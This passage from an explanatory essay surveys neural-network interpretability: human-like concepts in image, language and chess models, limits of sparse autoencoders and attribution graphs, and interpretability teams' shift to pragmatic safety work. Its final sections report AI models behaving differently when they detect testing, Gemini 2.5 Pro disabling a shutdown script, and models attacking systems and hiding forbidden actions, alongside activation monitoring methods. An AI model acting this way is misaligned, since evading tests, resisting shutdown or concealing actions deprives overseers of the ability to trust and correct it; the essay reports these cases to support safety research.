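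The third step does not follow from the first two. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use cues that people also use, such as overall shape or laces. But it could instead use the fine texture of knitted wool, which people rarely rely on, or a background that is common in photographs of shoes. Any of these cues could give the right answer on ordinary test images.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate and do many different things. An image classifier doesn't need to do either, and it can use shortcuts for simple tasks. This objection to expecting human-like concepts is weaker for language models, which learn from text people wrote to communicate and have to predict text on a wide range of subjects.

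The most striking evidence against the third step comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for people to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben describes work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 which concluded that networks also use patterns that people do not, and that these patterns reliably predict the right label in new, natural images. Such patterns are useful features rather than shortcuts, so a network that makes this kind of error may not have learned something meaningless.

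Freiesleben does not conclude that networks lack human concepts. Transfer learning shows that they learn more than accidents of one dataset, and some of what they learn corresponds to familiar human concepts. For example, probing and steering together showed that an image network uses the colour red to recognise fire engines. But such methods can mislabel what they find. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the example images, a direction labelled "basketball" may actually represent "orange".

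Freiesleben is more doubtful that single neurons or channels hold human concepts. A well-known study of image networks counted a channel as matching a concept if the image regions that activated it overlapped by as little as 4 per cent with the regions people had marked. Up to 37 channels in one network matched "airplane". His own standard requires some part of the network to be active when the concept applies, and changing that part must change how the network uses the concept.

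He concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people do not use probably outnumber those they do. Nobody has a way to count either kind to check this. Most of his evidence comes from image classifiers, and the findings for language models are different.

### Familiar concepts in language and chess

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, asked language models to supply the word that matched a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 80 per cent of the time after seeing one example of the task and 89 per cent after 24.

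The researchers then compared the model's activations for these descriptions with human judgments. On a standard list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The model's activations predicted 52 per cent of their choices, compared with 43 per cent for the older vectors and 33 per cent for guessing. People do not always agree on such choices, so no method could reach 100 per cent.

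Across 67 language models, those that did well on the reverse dictionary task also arranged concepts in similar ways. They may have converged on human concepts only because they all learned from human writing, not because the structure of the world led them there. Better performance also doesn't always bring a network closer to people. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites evidence that better object-recognition networks often match human judgments of similarity less well.

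Chess offers a cleaner test because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It became far stronger than any person, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. AlphaZero cannot have copied these concepts from people, so it seems to have learned some of them because they are useful for playing chess.

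Human concepts may not account for everything a strong chess network represents. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The researchers describe the deeper representations as alien. But the later layers may just drop information that is no longer useful once the network is close to choosing a move, as later layers in image networks do. Low accuracy shows only that human concepts are harder to recover from those layers, not that other concepts have replaced them.

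### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that helps to explain why it chooses one plan over another. They began with positions in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rated worse. They looked for a vector with as few nonzero entries as possible whose dot product with the activations was higher at each step of the chosen line than of the worse ones.

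In an invented example, the activations are (2, 5) and then (3, 6) along the chosen line, and (2, 1) and then (4, 2) along a worse one. The vector (0, 1) gives 5 and 6 for the chosen line and 1 and 2 for the worse one. The vector (1, 1) also separates them, but the method selects (0, 1) because it is simpler. For some concepts, the researchers reversed the comparison because a plan can also succeed by avoiding something.

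Most vectors found this way would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the program improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

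The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games described it more accurately than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. The filter is a reasonable test of whether a concept appears in human play, but it cannot show that no player has ever thought of it.

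Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no names or explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
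|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. But the numbers are small, and the first grandmaster accounts for almost half of the gain. No comparison group studied other difficult puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think such experienced players are less open to this effect. The study therefore makes it plausible that people can learn these concepts, but does not show how much of the improvement came from them.

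One of the puzzles shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. That trade normally loses, but here it gave White the better position, only because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. A second puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces are familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something people already know. The grandmaster who studied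 this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

### Concepts without names

A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts may pass a test on new positions but be unable to put the concept into words, which the definition of "readable" requires. Calling such a representation "unreadable" is still too strong, because someone outside the network has learned to use at least part of its content.

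A concept that is foreign to humans can also become a human one. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and he points out that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago. If players began discussing AlphaZero's plans and agreed on a name for one of them, that plan would become a human concept in the same way.

But learning by example takes a lot of work. Some of the best players in the world each worked through 36 to 48 hard puzzles to make modest progress on three or four concepts. They also had a program whose moves they could trust as the right answers, which people rarely have outside games. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could master. An inspector who learned an unnamed concept this way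 might recognise it in new cases, but would have to teach it to each colleague with examples instead of a written description.

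## What remains unexplained

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron poles in one language model have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who criticised Cammarata's essay, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the top models work. Both estimates could be right because they measure different things.

### What a percentage can measure

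Researchers have used at least four measures of how much of a network they can read:

| Measure | Reported figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a label | About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | What the neurons do in combination |
| Activity rebuilt | At least 65% of the variation halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet | Whether anyone understands the features used |
| Behavior explained | Satisfying insight into about 25% of prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Much of the computation, even on those prompts |
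| Performance recovered from descriptions alone | 73% of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Times when the neuron is only weakly active |

A high score on one measure can go with a very low score on another. Suppose researchers have a 0.9 probability of understanding each neuron, independently of the others, and an answer depends on 100 neurons. The probability that they understand all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. Real answers may depend on far more neurons, since the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 per token to keep its error close to normal. This calculation is illustrative and is not Hilton's. It also sets a harsh standard, because an account that lacks one neuron in ten may still be good.

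Hilton's *Low probability estimation* offers a demanding formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, based on a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, someone who understands a network's mechanism should be able to estimate its average behavior from the weights at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. Such estimates could be valuable for rare behavior. If a model does something harmful on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99 percent chance of missing it, whereas a calculation from the weights doesn't depend on finding an example.

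Labels such as "text about Colorado" are not enough to make this calculation, so a network could have a correct label on every neuron and still count as almost entirely unexplained. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that still lacked a full explanation, even though each had fewer than 1,500 weights.

The size of today's advanced models may also rule out a complete account of them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that their weights fill terabytes, and doubts that any explanation could cover so much and still be short enough for people to grasp. An explanation only 0.01 per cent the size of one terabyte would still take up 100 megabytes, or roughly 17 million words of plain text. This is a good argument against one person ever understanding a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining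 a particular behavior, which may depend mainly on a small part of the model.

### The part that sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

Every SAE leaves an error, the difference between the original activation vector and the rebuilt one. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet missed up to 35 per cent of the variation, and the fully trained one that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B missed 15 per cent. These percentages understate the error's length because variation is a squared distance. The square roots of 0.35 and 0.15 are about 0.59 and 0.39, so the error is typically up to 59 per cent as long as the activation's distance from the average for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 39 per cent for Gemma-2-2B.

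Bricken and colleagues measured what this error costs by running their one-layer model on the rebuilt activations. Researchers often report the result of such a test as a share:

share recovered = (error without the layer − error with the rebuilt layer) / (error without the layer − normal error)

The share of performance recovered by a rebuilt layer depends heavily on how much removing the layer would raise the model's prediction error. Suppose the normal error is 2.0 and the rebuilt layer raises it to 2.2. If removing the layer would raise the error to 10, the share recovered is 7.8/8, or 97.5 per cent. If removing it would raise the error only to 2.5, the share is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, even though the model with the rebuilt layer has the same error in both cases.

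In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at one place in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so even a very large SAE lost much of what separates a leading model from a considerably weaker one.

The error also contains things that matter. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, report that the error "shows no signs of going away". They don't think it is just interference between features in superposition, because larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones leave in the error. They also don't know how small the error would have to be for an SAE to count as a success.

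Making the dictionary larger does reduce the error, but it doesn't always make the network easier to understand. Lewis Smith, a member of the same team, argues in a personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), that a dictionary with a separate entry for every piece of training data could rebuild all of it perfectly without explaining anything. Smith also imagines a network that represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes. The right description has six entries, but a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, it might learn 1,000 entries instead of 30, which could give excellent reconstructions but hide the simple system behind them.

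### From features to mechanisms

A list of features does not explain how the network computes them. Smith gives the example of a feature for Arabic. The explanation is short if the feature responds only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, but if it is also sensitive to grammar, the explanation must also cover how the network recognises the grammar.

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace these steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study how Claude finds the opposite of "small". It works as follows:

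1. Run the model on one prompt and record its activations and attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones.
2. Build a copy in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons, and keep the recorded attention patterns.
3. Add an error term wherever the copy differs from the original, so that it gives exactly the same answer on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature and error term contributes directly to later features and to the answer.
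5. Remove the weakest contributions and group features with similar roles.
6. Change some of the remaining features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts the effect.

Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a later feature. It contributes 3 to the later feature's input. If an error term contributes another 1, the graph explains three quarters of that input, and the remaining quarter has no interpretation.

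This example shows why a graph can reproduce the answer exactly without fully explaining it. The copy needs its error terms, which could contain an important step. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another, even though on some tasks that selection is most of the computation.

These limits help explain why the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask chatbots. The figure is more useful as a caution about the published examples, which come from the successful cases, than as a measure of how much of Claude anyone understands.

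In one successful case, the graph for the sum 36 + 59 contains two main parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other combines 6 and 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph shows no such procedure.

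Claude wasn't necessarily lying. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and it learned to add by predicting the right numbers, so nothing in this training required its explanation to match its method. But the example shows that an observer can't fill the gaps in a graph by asking the model what it did.

A graph also covers only one prompt. Superposition makes it difficult to give a general account of how features affect each other on every prompt. In the triangle of features from the toy model, an early layer might write A along (1, 0), and a later layer might read B along (−0.5, 0.87). The dot product is −0.5, so A seems to suppress B even if a link between them serves no purpose in the network. Researchers on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, call such links "interference weights" and would like to separate them from the real ones.

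Separating real links from interference matters because there are so many possible links. The 30 million features used for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. If even one pair in a million had a real link, there would be 450 million to understand, scattered among far more meaningless ones. The Anthropic researchers think it likely that studies of a model's alignment can ignore interference, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole network this way.

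### When several circuits fit

Even a well-tested circuit may not be the only one that accounts for a behavior. Suppose an output switches on when its input reaches 1, and neurons A and B each send it 1 whenever they detect French text. A circuit with only A reproduces the behavior, and so does a circuit with only B or with both. Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, so an observer could conclude that neither matters. With ten such neurons, any group of one or more would work, giving 1,023 possible circuits.

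Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this ambiguity in trained networks. The networks computed logical functions and were small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. A larger network doing a complicated task might have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can check every candidate in a language model.

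Large models also show self-repair: when a researcher switches off one part, later parts make up for it. Nanda and colleagues say this prevents researchers from getting clean information from interventions, and they list it among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far away.

A stricter definition of a good explanation can remove some of the ambiguity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanatory faithfulness, or how well an explanation fits a model, is well defined. If an explanation must match the network's internal activity as well as its answer, only the circuit with both A and B passes in the first example, because both neurons are active. This standard is harder to apply when the explanation uses features from a transcoder, because those features only approximate the network's activity.

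The ambiguity matters most when someone wants to remove a behavior. A developer who found and deleted only the circuit with A would see that the model still recognized French, and would then have to search for B. A monitor that tracked only A could fail without warning if later training weakened A but not B.

### Whether features carry everything

Smith's essay suggests that even a complete dictionary of features, with no error and a correct label on every entry, might omit part of what a network has learned. Smith criticises the strong feature hypothesis, which assumes that the network represents everything it uses along directions and that people can understand each direction by itself. If both assumptions were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole model.

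Smith accepts that many features are directions, but draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess player who pictures the board in their mind still has to apply the rules to that picture to choose a legal move, which is almost the same problem as applying them to the real board. At some point, part of the system must simply behave as the rules require. A network could therefore have circuits that always move knights correctly but no feature that stands for how knights move, which Dennett calls tacit representation.

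AlphaZero is a more extreme example. If it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A, the program represents its decision, but the reason may exist only in the search as a whole. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls the network many times, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible but doesn't establish how common it is in language models.

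The arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are more relevant evidence. None of the rules needs to represent what subtraction is, but the researchers could still describe most of the important neurons in words. So tacit knowledge can still be readable, though an observer may have to describe what the parts do together instead of finding one place where the network stores the rule.

The second assumption also has problems. A network might keep track of how many times it has repeated an internal step, as a computer program counts passes through a loop. This count could lie along a single direction without matching anything in the input or output, so the texts that activate that direction would look unrelated. To interpret it, an observer would first have to understand the procedure that uses the count.

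A feature's meaning may also depend on which circuit uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found SAE features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. But judging by the texts that activated them most strongly across a large dataset, many seemed to have a narrower role. A single label would be wrong, or at least misleading, in one of these settings.

These arguments weaken the plan to make AI safe by listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although no part of it represents that goal. If a model could pursue a harmful goal in the same way, the list would not reveal it. But Smith distinguishes guaranteeing that a model is safe from searching for examples of deception. The search can succeed if some deception involves explicit features,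 even if not all of it does.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with their own team's progress and that of others. They think that networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behavior, along with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. In their view, nearly all of the field's successes concern the legible structure.

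Newer chatbots that work through a task by writing long passages and using other software are much harder to trace than ones that supply the next word. But newer models also do things that researchers can usefully study with partial knowledge. Nanda and colleagues now judge a method by whether it works on a safety-related task rather than by how accurately it reconstructs activations.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda emphasises how simple the method was. The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking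 to a real user. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in the result. A direction for "this is a test" could also contain something related to bad behavior, in which case subtracting it might cause the behavior instead of revealing it. They do not think this happened, but a fuller understanding of the direction would settle the question.

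The team still considers SAEs good for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that track whether a model can recall anything about a person or place. Steering with these features made a model either make up an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

One reader of the announcement objected that researchers can rarely predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely benefits within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, and their team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. They also say they can't rule out that more time and money would make complete reverse-engineering possible. The change is therefore evidence that full understanding is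 slow and expensive, but not that networks are unreadable in principle.

They argued, in part, that researchers can often avoid looking inside a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the reasoning the model had written before acting. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When the researchers said clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

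This approach depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, and newer models do so less reliably. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That would make their safety harder to confirm, because an observer who sees only good behavior cannot tell whether the model has good aims or has recognized that it is being tested.

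Anthropic gives this as one reason for its change of priorities, which Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring a model's activations for problems that its output does not reveal. An earlier audit, published on Transformer Circuits Thread, had shown the need for such monitoring. Anthropic researchers used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which it believed, but did not say, that someone was testing it. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

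Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model represented about its situation when it acted. Knowing this can be useful even if most of the network remains unexplained, much as subtracting one direction was enough to correct the tests of Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also wants to predict what training will do. According to Lindsey, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training a model on a few thousand bad answers about one subject changed its behavior on many others. To explain why the effects of one kind of training spread and those of another do not, researchers would have to find out which representations each one changes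 and where else the model uses them.
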